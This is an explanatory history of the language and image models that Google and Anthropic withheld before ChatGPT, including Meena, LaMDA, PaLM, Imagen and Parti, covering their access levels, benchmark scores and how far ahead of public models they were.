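# Google's withheld language and image models before ChatGPT, 2020 to 2022

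## What did Google and Anthropic hold back, and what could the public use?

Between January 2020 and June 2022, Google announced five AI systems that could chat, answer questions or draw pictures from written descriptions: Meena, LaMDA, PaLM, Imagen and Parti. Its researchers published papers about all five, but almost nobody outside the company could use them. OpenAI, a smaller company in San Francisco, was meanwhile selling access to its own language models, and on 30 November 2022 it released the chatbot ChatGPT on the web to anyone who opened an account. Google opened a rival, Bard, less than four months later. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, trained a first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not offer Claude to the public until March 2023.

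Google's five systems and the early Claude were withheld models, meaning that their developers had trained them and could have offered them to outsiders but did not, whether or not they published a paper. People looking back on the period tend to treat three independent claims about these models as one. The claims are that the models scored better than anything the public had, that they came out late, and that they were secret.

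### Language models, chatbots and image generators

A language model is a program that continues text by predicting which words are likely to come next, adding one of them, and repeating the process. Google's *Try Bard and share your feedback*, the post that opened Bard to the public, calls such a model a "prediction engine". Always choosing the most likely word would make the replies unimaginative, so the program's makers include some randomness in the choice.

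The predictions come from a neural network, a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train the network, engineers run it on existing text, compare its guess for the next word with the actual next word, and shift the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. They repeat this across billions of words. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size. Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, reported 2.6 billion parameters for Meena, which made it 1.7 times as large as OpenAI's GPT-2. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, reported 540 billion for PaLM, about two hundred times Meena's figure.

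A chatbot of this kind is a language model that receives the conversation so far and writes the next turn. Google built Meena for that purpose and trained it on 341 gigabytes of text from public social-media conversations, with up to seven earlier turns as context for each reply. Google also trained its successor, LaMDA, on dialogue. PaLM was a more general model, trained on web pages, books, Wikipedia and computer code as well as conversations.

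There are two ways to adapt a general model to a particular task. Few-shot prompting means putting a handful of worked examples into the input without changing the model's parameters. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which does change the parameters. On a test of school arithmetic, Narang and Chowdhery showed PaLM eight solved problems and then asked it a new one. The previous record on that test belonged to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that researchers had fine-tuned on 7,500 problems and connected to a calculator and a separate answer-checker. The difference between the two scores reflects the methods as much as the models, and the same problem affects almost every test from these years.

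Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a kind of fine-tuning in which people rate a model's answers. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those ratings, then adjust the language model until its answers earn higher predicted ratings. *Google Cloud advances generative AI at I/O* (Yang, 2023) announced RLHF as a service for selected cloud customers in May 2023. OpenAI had already used it for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that was better at following instructions, and ChatGPT came out of the same line of work. PaLM, in the form Google announced, was a very large text predictor that had not been through RLHF or yet been taught to behave like an assistant.

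*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes Imagen, which turns a written description into a picture in stages. A language model that Google had trained only on text first converts the description into lists of numbers. A diffusion model, trained to recover pictures after noise has been added to them, then uses those numbers to turn pure noise step by step into a matching image 64 pixels square. Two more diffusion models enlarge the image, first to 256 pixels square and then to 1,024.

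Unlike Imagen, Parti treats a picture as a sequence of codes and produces a new sequence from the prompt, much as a language model produces words. Google's *How AI creates photorealistic images from text* compares this method to puzzle pieces. The largest Parti had 20 billion parameters and Imagen's three diffusion models had 3 billion together, but the designs differ too much for comparing these counts to be of much use. Google presented the two as complementary.

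### From a paper to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the publicly known systems of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open. At any of the four levels between fully closed and fully open, the developer can admit everyone or limit access to users it selects by invitation or waitlist.

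For the most closed systems, outsiders get a paper and perhaps some sample outputs. Solaiman warns that developers can pick samples that make the system look better than it is.

Google offered a restricted public demo of LaMDA through an app, AI Test Kitchen. SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022) reported that the app began to open on 25 August 2022 to small groups of users in the United States who had asked to join. When it reached New Zealand that October, Google (2022) said users could name a place and explore it in imagination, have a goal broken down into smaller tasks, or talk about dogs "and only dogs". Filters blocked offensive or dangerous material. Users could form an impression of LaMDA's fluency but could not set it an exam or a programming problem, so the demo gave outsiders very little basis for comparing it with GPT-3. 9to5Google's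 *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos* (2022) reported that on 2 November 2022 Google previewed two similarly restricted image-generation tasks, one for drawing imaginary cities and another for drawing monsters, both "coming soon".

OpenAI offered DALL-E 2, its image generator, through a waitlist, which gave people a more general tool but let them in slowly. When Google announced Imagen, OpenAI was admitting 1,000 people a week, according to Information Age's *Google's new AI can generate weird photos*, while Google had no plans for public testing.

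An API, or application programming interface, lets outside developers send requests to a model that stays on its owner's computers. The owner can monitor users, limit their requests and revoke their access. Users get far more freedom than in a demo, enough to run large sets of tests. Solaiman gives the example of EleutherAI, an open research collective, whose testing software let people work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API.

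With open weights, the developer releases the model's trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it or remove its safety filters. The developer cannot undo the release. Even a plan to open the weights gradually may fail. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, began with hosted access, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. Open weights are only part of a fully open release, which *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) defines as also including the source code, the training data and everything else that went into the model.

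Companies' own labels for access can be misleading. At Google in 2023, a "private preview" was for developers the company selected, while a "preview" was open to anyone with a Google Cloud account. *Google Cloud expands availability of enterprise-ready generative AI* (Barkley, 2023) described Imagen as "generally available", but customers still needed approval through a sales representative to generate images.

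This ladder is still in use. One interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends the same order, with papers first, then an API or a playground, and the weights once people understand the risks better. But developers choose each step themselves, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out in arguing that regulators should run such schemes instead. In Solaiman's charts of systems from 2018 to 2022, Google and its sister company DeepMind have the most closed systems, and OpenAI most often restricts access without closing it completely. The charts are not exhaustive, and they leave out models that developers had reworked with RLHF, including ChatGPT.

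### Published models and secret ones

Solaiman puts Imagen at the fully closed level, though anybody could read how it worked. The same level also includes systems that only a select group inside the company knows about, even after training has ended.

Google published work on its five models but withheld the models themselves. Adiwardana and Luong wrote in January 2020 that they were "not currently releasing an external research demo" of Meena, though they might share the trained model with researchers in the coming months. *LaMDA*, Google's post introducing the model of that name, doesn't offer access to it. Google Research "decided not to release code or a public demo" of Imagen. A forum post, *Google's new text-to-image model*, quotes a similar decision not to release Parti's models, code or data until Google had further safeguards in place.

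Anthropic, by contrast, did not announce its early Claude in 2022. OpenAI likewise did not announce GPT-4 when it finished training in August 2022, and the model became public only on 14 March 2023. OpenAI therefore already had a stronger, unannounced model when it released ChatGPT.

Saharia and colleagues published the sizes of Imagen's networks, the number of training steps and the techniques that had improved its images, so a rival with enough computers could start from there. A company that publishes a model's details but withholds the model may therefore help others catch up. Rivals had no such description of the early Claude or of GPT-4. Evidence about secret models also tends to come late and from the developer, whereas Google's papers at least recorded some scores at the time.

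A model can also move from one group to the other. Google kept Meena secret for years before the 2020 paper, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal account. Google first showed LaMDA on 18 May 2021 (The Next Web, 2021), in two prerecorded conversations. It published a detailed paper in January 2022, so for about eight months outsiders knew that LaMDA existed but had very little to judge it by.

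### What existed, and what people could use

Google released its systems piecemeal, usually as smaller versions or successors. Pichai (2023) announced Bard on 6 February 2023 in *An important next step on our AI journey*, opening it only to "trusted testers". Bard ran on a much smaller version of LaMDA, which needed less computing power and so could serve more people. Users in the United States and Britain could sign up from 21 March, and by late May Bard was available in 180 countries, according to *Google Research at I/O 2023* (Manyika and Dean, 2023).

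Google released PaLM through the PaLM API, which it opened to selected developers on 14 March 2023 (Huffman and Woodward, 2023, *PaLM API & MakerSuite*). They got one "efficient" model, with other sizes to follow. A forum post, *PaLM API and MakerSuite*, noted that GPT-4 and Claude had come out within the same hours and suggested that Google might have rushed. In May, *Introducing PaLM 2* (Ghahramani, 2023) presented a successor that already ran in more than 25 Google products and features, and Google opened it to every Google Cloud account (Yang).

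Imagen took the longest to reach the public. Selected cloud customers had access in May 2023, and approved customers in July. Some people used it inside Search or Google Slides, but ordinary users didn't get a general-purpose version until early 2024, when Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* announced image generation in Bard.

In the table below, the middle column lists models that outsiders could not use at each date. The right-hand column lists everything that at least some outsiders could use, and under what conditions.

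| Date | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| February to November 2019 | Larger versions of GPT-2, until OpenAI released each in turn | GPT-2 (OpenAI), open weights in four sizes |
| 28 January 2020 | Meena (Google), paper only | |
| April 2020 | | BlenderBot (Facebook), a chatbot with open weights |
| June 2020 | | GPT-3 API (OpenAI), by waitlist until November 2021 |
| 18 May 2021 | LaMDA (Google), announcement only | |
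| January 2022 | | InstructGPT (OpenAI), through the API |
| Spring 2022 | Early Claude (Anthropic), secret | |
| 4 April 2022 | PaLM (Google), paper only | |
| April 2022 | | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI), by waitlist until September |
| 23 May 2022 | Imagen (Google), paper only | |
| June 2022 | Parti (Google), paper only | |
| July 2022 | | Midjourney, an image generator, in open beta |
| August 2022 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) finishes training, secret | Stable Diffusion (Stability AI), open weights; LaMDA in AI Test Kitchen, three set tasks for a few users |
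| November 2022 | | A successor to InstructGPT in the API (text-davinci-003); ChatGPT on 30 November |
| 6 February 2023 | | Bard (Google), trusted testers |
| 14 March 2023 | | GPT-4; Claude; PaLM API for selected developers |
| 21 March 2023 | | Bard, by sign-up in the US and UK |
| 10 May 2023 | | PaLM 2, any Google Cloud account; Imagen on Google Cloud, trusted testers |
| 18 July 2023 | | Imagen on Google Cloud, approved customers |
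| Early 2024 | | Imagen 2 in Bard, most countries |

### Three measures of a gap

"Google was two years ahead" could mean several things, and three measures keep them apart.

The score gap is the difference between the scores of a withheld system and the best one the public could use, on the same test at the same date. It is measured in points, not months, and can be large on one test and zero on another.

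The catch-up lag is the time from a withheld system's announcement until any developer offers the public an equal system, or zero if the public already had one. The release lag is the time from the announcement until the system's own developer makes it, or a version of it, generally available. A secret model has no announcement, so its catch-up lag is counted from the end of training.

Suppose a company announces a chatbot, Heron, on 1 January, keeps it private for two years, and then releases it. Heron scores 70 on some test when it is announced, and a rival's public API already scores 72. Heron's release lag is 24 months, and its catch-up lag is zero because the public already had something as good. Now suppose the best public model in January scored only 60, and another firm released one on 1 June that scored 70. Heron then starts with a score gap of ten points and has a catch-up lag of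 five months. Its release lag is still 24 months, because release lag measures how long the company held back its own model, not what the public was missing.

Real cases are harder to measure, mostly because "generally" can be read in more than one way. Imagen's release lag is nearly 14 months if approved cloud customers count as general availability, and about 20 if the measure waits for Imagen 2 in Bard. The phrase "or a version of it" also complicates the comparison. When a company releases its full model, the public has an equally good model by that day, so the catch-up lag cannot be longer than the release lag. It can be longer when the company releases only a cut-down version. Bard's opening in March 2023 ended LaMDA's release lag at 22 months, but Bard ran on a much smaller LaMDA, so the date doesn't show when the public first had a chatbot as good as the one Google had shown in 2021.

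## How far ahead of public chatbots were Meena and LaMDA?

In January 2020 Meena scored far above every public chatbot Google tested it against. By the end of April the public could download a chatbot that people preferred to Meena. LaMDA's lead is much harder to establish. Google compared LaMDA with people and with the same model before fine-tuning, and the well-known claim that LaMDA was better than ChatGPT came from a journalist who published no scores.

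### Meena and the SSA test

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, built Meena from 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. They removed messages that were very short, contained a web address, appeared more than 100 times or that an automatic classifier marked as offensive, which left 867 million replies. They trained Meena only to predict the next token (a word or part of one) of each reply, with no separate reward for good conversation. Training took 30 days on 2,048 processor cores and went through the whole collection 164 times.

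The team tracked progress with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, and the best version of Meena reached 10.2. But a model can predict text well and still converse poorly, so people also had to judge the replies.

For this Google devised the Sensibleness and Specificity Average, or SSA. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, read each reply and first decide whether it makes sense in context. A reply that is confusing, contradictory or factually wrong fails. If the reply passes, they decide whether it is specific to this conversation. Suppose somebody writes that they love tennis. "That's nice" makes sense, but it would fit dozens of other remarks, so it is not specific. A reply about Roger Federer is. Replies that make no sense count as not specific either. The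 score is then

SSA = (percentage of replies that are sensible + percentage that are specific) / 2

Raters also judged whether replies were specific, because a bot can score well on sensibleness by being dull. To show this, Adiwardana and colleagues wrote GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, Microsoft's neural chatbot. But none of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its SSA, the average of the two scores, was 35%, while DialoGPT's was 51%.

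In the static version of the test, each bot replied to the same 1,477 short conversation openings. In the interactive version, people chatted with the bot about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns. Google collected about 100 of these conversations for most of the bots, which gave at least 700 replies to label for each. In the interactive results, which are the ones usually quoted, Meena scored 79% and people talking to each other scored 86%. Mitsuku and Cleverbot, two chatbots that anyone could use on the web, tied at 56%. DialoGPT scored 48%, and XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot with a large following, scored 31%. Of the human replies, 97% made sense but only 75% were specific.

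Meena scored 23 points higher than the best public chatbots in the test. Some of that lead came from changes made after training. The basic system wrote 20 possible replies and sent the most probable one, and scored 72%. Limiting each choice to the 40 most likely tokens raised the score to 74%. The remaining five points came from a hand-written rule that discarded any reply too similar to something already said. Before that rule was added, about a third of the conversations became repetitive towards the end. In one, Meena kept answering questions by saying that it would love to go to Japan, even when the user asked whether it was lying. Without these additions, Meena would still have led by 16 points.

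Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledged that several of the rivals were not at their best. Mitsuku had won the Loebner Prize, a contest for humanlike chatbots, five times, but Google tested the free website version, not the one that had competed. DialoGPT's makers had not released the program that chooses its words, so Google wrote a substitute. XiaoIce was running in a reduced form, and most of the volunteers shared one account. Its makers had also designed it to keep people coming back over months, which SSA does not measure. But Cleverbot had no comparable handicap and also scored 56%, so the gap does not depend on the weakened rivals.

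A bigger reason for doubt is that SSA tested little besides small talk, at which Meena was clearly better than the public bots. Fourteen-turn conversations leave little room for anything beyond hobbies and films, and greetings and goodbyes take up a good part of them. The static openings included no arithmetic and no serious factual questions. The raters also disagreed fairly often, with 76% agreement on whether a reply made sense and 66% on whether it was specific.

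### Facebook's answer to Meena

When Roller, Dinan and colleagues introduced Facebook's BlenderBot in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* in April 2020, they objected to how Google had tested Meena. Nobody else could repeat the test, because Google had not released the model, the 1,477 openings or the exact wording of the questions it put to raters. They also wrote that Google employees had held the conversations and had known which bot they were talking to, since the transcripts contain phrases such as "Hi Meena!". The two papers conflict on who held the conversations. Google's team described crowdworkers chatting with Meena, and used company volunteers only for Mitsuku, XiaoIce and the conversations between people. The greetings do suggest that some testers knew the bot's name.

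Facebook also objected that SSA is only a stand-in for what one really wants to know, so it asked raters directly. It showed them two complete conversations side by side, one with each bot, and asked which speaker they would rather talk to for a long time and which sounded more human. It used Google's published transcripts for Meena and collected 100 new conversations for each of its own models, with the same opening and minimum length that Google had used.

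| Facebook model | Preferred over Meena for a long conversation | Judged more human than Meena |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters, Reddit training only | 53% | 56% |
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned, no minimum reply length | 50% | 46% |
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned, with minimum reply length | 75% | 65% |
| 9.4 billion, fine-tuned, with minimum reply length | 67% | 66% |

The 75% is slightly inflated because it is the best result among nine variants. But seven of the nine beat Meena on that question by more than chance would explain. Google had also removed some toxic conversations from the transcripts it published, and Roller and colleagues noted that this might affect the comparison. If anything, the removal should have helped Meena.

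The winning model had almost exactly as many parameters as Meena, so size does not explain the result. Facebook fine-tuned it on small collections of conversations in which crowdworkers had shown personality, knowledge or empathy, and forced every reply to be at least 20 tokens long. Both steps mattered, and without the minimum length the same fine-tuned model only tied with Meena. With the minimum, its replies averaged 21 tokens, about twice the length of Meena's, so raters preferred it partly because it said more. That is a real advantage in a conversation, but Google could have quickly changed the same setting in Meena.

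In the same kind of test, Facebook's best model came out almost level with people, 49% to 51%, while Meena lost to people by 28% to 72%. Facebook's researchers did not think they had solved conversation, and they attributed the near-even result to short, shallow chats. When they tested the model harder, it repeated itself, forgot what it had just been told and made up facts. They also tried it on a joke from one of Google's transcripts, in which Meena says that a cow went to Harvard to study "bovine sciences" and that horses go to "Hayvard". Google's team could not find the joke in the training data. The Facebook model said it understood the connection between hay, horses and Harvard, but its next answers showed that it did not. Fox Business mentions puns about cows and horses in describing a Google chatbot built on technology "more powerful than anything else available at the time". That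 description fits Meena reasonably well as of January 2020.

Meena's lead over public chatbots lasted about three months at most, judged by which bot people preferred. Google announced Meena on 28 January 2020, and Facebook released BlenderBot's weights and code in April. Nobody ran BlenderBot through Google's SSA test, and most people could not run a model of BlenderBot's size at home. Google's published work made it easier for Facebook to catch up. Facebook roughly copied Meena's design for its 2.7-billion-parameter model and followed Google's published method for collecting conversations.

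### How LaMDA wrote a reply

The biggest version of LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, and Google trained it on 1.56 trillion words, nearly 40 times as many. Half of the training text came from conversations on public forums, and the rest came from web pages, Wikipedia, and programming sites. Training took almost 58 days on 1,024 of Google's own chips.

Google then fine-tuned LaMDA on human ratings equal to less than 0.001% of the original training data. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with the model, and others marked whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. "Interesting" meant likely to catch someone's attention, or unexpected, witty or insightful. Google had added this criterion because a reply can make sense and fit the question but still be useless, such as advice to throw a ball by first picking it up and then throwing it. Another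 8,000 conversations covered safety, including some in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a harmful reply. The model learned from these labels to predict how people would rate a reply, so the same network could write replies and grade them.

When a user sends a message, the model first writes several candidate replies. Google gave the number as 16 for the model before fine-tuning. Next, the model estimates how safe each candidate is, and the system drops any that fall below a set threshold. It ranks the rest by the formula

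score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that raters would give the reply that label. The highest possible score is 5.

In an invented example, a user writes that they have just started growing tomatoes on a balcony, and two candidate replies pass the safety filter. Candidate A is "That's nice." Candidate B suggests planting basil in the same pot, because both plants like sun and regular water.

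| | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "That's nice." | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.94 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 3.09 |
| B: the basil suggestion | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 2.70 + 0.85 + 0.30 = 3.85 |

B wins comfortably, although it is slightly less likely to make sense. Because sense has triple weight, A would have won if the model had estimated B's chance of making sense at below about 0.65, and the user would have got the dull reply.

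The winning response was still only a draft. LaMDA had access to a calculator, a translator and a search system that could return snippets of web pages with their addresses. Google fine-tuned the model further on conversations in which crowdworkers had looked up LaMDA's claims and corrected them, so that it learned to do the same. It read the draft and produced either a query for the tools or a message for the user. If it produced a query, the results were added to its input and it tried again, up to a fixed limit of queries, which was four in Google's example.

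In that example, a user asked about the Australian sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. The model's draft reply praised her work and added that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. That was almost certainly false, since Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. The model searched twice for the two names together. Neither result supported the claim, but the second mentioned that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before she took up sculpture. The final reply left out Miró, mentioned the flower arrangement instead and included a link.

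### LaMDA against people

Google tested the largest model at three stages. The figures are percentages of replies that earned each label.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning for quality and safety | Full LaMDA, with search tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | 80.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| Specificity | 49.8 | 77.1 | 79.0 |
| Interestingness | 15.8 | 23.2 | 25.7 |
| Safety | 88.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 |
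| Groundedness | 57.9 | 67.9 | 73.2 |
| Informativeness | 41.3 | 50.5 | 62.3 |

Groundedness measures what share of the replies that make claims about the outside world are supported by a known source. Informativeness is the share of all replies that contain supported claims about the outside world. Google found that LaMDA gave a source in 65% of the replies that needed one.

Fine-tuning raised some of these scores more than size did. The smallest LaMDA had 2 billion parameters, fewer than Meena, but after fine-tuning 74.8% of its replies were specific, compared with 49.8% for the 137-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning. Safety hardly improved with size alone, as one would expect of a model that has learned to imitate both safe and unsafe text.

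Google measured LaMDA's sensibleness and specificity using the same 1,477 openings it had used for Meena. Averaging LaMDA's two scores gives an SSA of about 86%, compared with about 72% for Meena's basic version and 82% for people. The raters and instructions had changed in two years, so LaMDA's four-point lead over people means little. But a test on which a chatbot appears to outdo people is no longer useful for ranking good chatbots. Google had reached much the same view when it added interestingness as a measure.

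For LaMDA, Google also collected new replies from crowdworkers, whose scores appear only in charts. It described the fine-tuned models as almost level with the crowdworkers on several measures and above them on interestingness. But it warned that this was a weak standard, because the crowdworkers had little training and earned a small flat fee, with nothing extra for good answers. On safety and groundedness, LaMDA was "still far from" even that standard. Crowdworkers with a search tool also scored far higher than LaMDA on informativeness, though those without one scored lower.

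More than a quarter of LaMDA's factual replies had no known source, and about one reply in 20 broke a safety rule in a test that included deliberate provocation. When Google had LaMDA play Mount Everest for educational purposes, it stayed in character in 91% of its messages, but about 30% contained facts that nobody could trace. In another conversation, LaMDA correctly wrote that Yuri Gagarin never went to the moon, but a few messages later wrote that he had brought back moon rocks. It used its calculator to add a nine-digit and a seven-digit number correctly, then got a subtraction problem about apples wrong. When the user reworded the question slightly, it answered that 6 of 184,624 apples remained.

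Google's comparison left out the chatbots and language models that the public could use, so we can't calculate a gap between their scores and LaMDA's on LaMDA's own conversational measures. The evidence has to come from elsewhere.

### Was LaMDA better than ChatGPT?

In early December 2022, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz called LaMDA "a more capable bot than ChatGPT" in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*. He had spoken to Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, who talked about Google's fear for its reputation. He also quoted Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who had called LaMDA sentient, predicting that it "would smoke ChatGPT". The article doesn't test the two against each other. A week later, in Fortune's *Big Tech sat out this year's generative A.I. craze*, Carpenter (2022) repeated Kantrowitz's phrase "similar, more powerful tech" but himself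 described LaMDA as "akin to ChatGPT".

The claim has some basis, since LaMDA could look things up and give links, while ChatGPT at its release had no internet access and, according to its own answers, no knowledge of anything after 2021. Former insiders might also have seen better versions than the one in the January 2022 paper, which Google described as a recipe and not the final LaMDA. Outsiders could not check, because the few who got into AI Test Kitchen could only try its set tasks.

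Outsiders do have tests of LaMDA as a language model, but these do not put it ahead. *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (2022), which describes a text editor called Wordcraft in which LaMDA suggested passages to professional writers, cites earlier work finding that LaMDA performed about as well as GPT-3 and other models of its size. GPT-3 was already on sale when Google announced LaMDA. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) reports a result that looks better for Google. Google researchers fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model, the same size as LaMDA, on many tasks phrased as instructions. Without any worked examples in the input, it beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 sets of questions. But that version of GPT-3 had received no such fine-tuning. InstructGPT had, and OpenAI made it the default in its API in January 2022.

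Google's own researchers then compared LaMDA with a newer OpenAI model. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave several models a few solved problems with the reasoning written out, so that the models would write out their own steps before answering. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, LaMDA got 14.3% right, while OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which any developer could use through the API, got 46.9%. Arithmetic slips explained little of LaMDA's low score, since having a calculator redo the sums raised it only to 17.8%. The researchers also read 50 of LaMDA's wrong answers and found major errors of meaning or coherence in 54% of them.

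In *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on 20 sets of questions. They printed its results beside the figures that Wei and colleagues had published for LaMDA. The table shows results for eight of the 20 sets, with every model writing out its reasoning.

| Task | LaMDA, with worked examples | text-davinci-002, with worked examples | ChatGPT, no examples |
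|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 14.3% | 46.9% | 78.9% |
| Varied word problems (SVAMP) | 37.5% | 68.9% | 77.5% |
| Multi-step arithmetic (MultiArith) | 44.9% | 91.7% | 95.8% |
| Everyday common sense (CSQA) | 57.9% | 73.5% | 71.5% |
| Working out dates | 26.8% | 52.1% | 72.6% |
| Yes-or-no questions with hidden steps (StrategyQA) | 65.4% | 65.4% | 55.5% |
| Joining the last letters of words | 77.5% | 59.0% | 70.2% |
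| Keeping track of coin flips | 99.6% | 97.2% | 65.8% |

ChatGPT is far ahead on arithmetic, even though it had no worked examples to help it. LaMDA's wins are narrower. The letter and coin tasks are artificial exercises with a fixed procedure, and seeing that procedure in worked examples gives a model a considerable advantage. LaMDA's results also depended on which examples it saw. It scored 99.6% on the coin task with one researcher's examples and 71.4% with another's. If we compare each model's better result, with or without written reasoning, ChatGPT leads on eight of the 11 tasks for which Qin and colleagues list both.

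These tests measured LaMDA's language model, not the whole chatbot. Wei and colleagues had LaMDA take the most likely token at every step, which bypasses the ranking of candidate responses, and they added the calculator separately. They also didn't test conversation, so LaMDA might have been the more charming conversational partner even though it failed at school arithmetic. But the figures do rule out the broad claim that the LaMDA of 2022 was a stronger model overall that Google withheld, because OpenAI's customers already had a model that was much better at reasoning months before ChatGPT appeared.

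The novelist Robin Sloan tested a writing assistant from Google's researchers before ChatGPT's release and soon found it of little use, Fortune (2023) reported. He thought such systems were impressive enough to raise his hopes but then let him down "in a thousand little ways". Sloan is only one writer, but he was using the tool for real work, unlike most of the people who praised LaMDA in public.

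### What LaMDA's training left out

For LaMDA, Google collected human ratings and trained a network to predict them, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). But Google mainly used the predictions to choose among replies LaMDA had already written, whereas OpenAI used such predictions to train the language model itself.

Choosing the best of several replies works well if the model writes good ones fairly often. If it answers a request well one time in five, the chance of at least one good answer in 16 independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%, and a reliable ranking will put that answer first. If it answers well only one time in a hundred, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, and most users will have no good answer to choose. RLHF can raise that one-in-a-hundred rate.

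Google also changed how LaMDA wrote. It used the predicted ratings to pick 800,000 good turns out of 2.5 million from the original training conversations, and trained the model further on those. But these turns still came from people chatting. Half of the original data came from forums, where people rarely do tasks such as drafting cover letters for each other. The ratings were also geared toward conversation. Raters judged whether a reply was sensible, specific, interesting, safe and well sourced. Google measured helpfulness only in two role-playing trials, where 65% of LaMDA's messages were helpful when it played Mount Everest and 57% when it played a music adviser.

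So one would expect LaMDA to do well in conversation and less well at tasks. Google's published sample conversations fit this. LaMDA made passable puns while playing a seal. When a user asked for a C++ program to reverse a piece of text, it wrote one that called a reversing function but did not define it. Its recipe for key lime pie had no lime juice. ChatGPT became famous for this kind of task, since its first users had it share recipes and review code. A few transcripts cannot show how often LaMDA failed at such tasks, and its lack of full RLHF does not prove that it was worse at conversation than ChatGPT.

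LaMDA's catch-up lag therefore depends on the use. For general language tasks it was about zero, because GPT-3 was roughly as good and some outsiders already had access to it when Google announced LaMDA in May 2021. For open conversation, the lag is harder to determine. Meta (formerly Facebook) put a new BlenderBot on the web in the summer of 2022, but users soon goaded it into racist remarks, and Carpenter thought it "rather rinky-dink" beside ChatGPT. If ChatGPT was the first public chatbot to equal LaMDA in conversation, the lag was 18 months. The lag was longer for answers that came with a link to a live source, because ChatGPT at its release did not yet match LaMDA there.

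## Was PaLM ahead of the best public text models?

PaLM was far ahead of GPT-3, which OpenAI had launched in 2020. Compared with the models OpenAI was selling by late 2022, PaLM scored higher on some tests and lower on others, usually by a few points, but it was well behind in programming. Google's researchers then improved PaLM with further training, and the improved versions led on exam questions. By then OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, which was better than all of them, but had not announced it.

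### PaLM's results in April 2022

Google trained PaLM on 6,144 of its own chips, more of them than anyone had yet used to train a model. Narang and Chowdhery compared PaLM with earlier large models on 29 common English tests, which included factual questions, sentence completion and reading comprehension. With few-shot prompting, PaLM beat the earlier models on 28 of the tests.

The announcement names six of the models PaLM beat. The public couldn't use five of them: Google's own GLaM and LaMDA, Gopher and Chinchilla from its sister company DeepMind, and Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. The sixth was GPT-3, which was nearly two years old by then and which developers could pay to use through OpenAI's API. Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) still counts GPT-3 among the "non-publicly available" models, since OpenAI had kept the weights.

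PaLM's lead over GPT-3 was large. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports that PaLM scored 69.3% and GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing would earn 25%. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, PaLM got 21.2% right and GPT-3 got 14.6%, both without worked examples.

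PaLM's lead over the best private model was much smaller. Only days earlier, DeepMind had described Chinchilla in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and reported a score of 67.6% on MMLU, already above the 63.4% that experts had forecast for June 2023. PaLM scored 1.7 points more than Chinchilla, with almost eight times as many parameters and more than four times as much computation. Google had trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, or fewer than 1.5 per parameter, which was very little text for a model of its size. Tay and colleagues thought more training could have improved it further. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) called PaLM "much less performant" than Meta's own 405-billion-parameter model, and credited the difference to a better understanding of how to balance model size and training.

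Google also tested PaLM on BIG-bench, a collection of unusual tasks that eventually grew to 204, written by 450 authors, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). On average across 58 of these tasks, PaLM, given five worked examples, scored higher than the average person who attempted them. The average person can be a weak standard, though, and human raters averaged only 34.5% on MMLU. An average over many tasks also hides failures. One BIG-bench task lists a series of steps and turns and asks whether they lead back to the starting point. PaLM answered this yes-or-no question correctly 55.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and it scored 7.6% on a set of physics questions.

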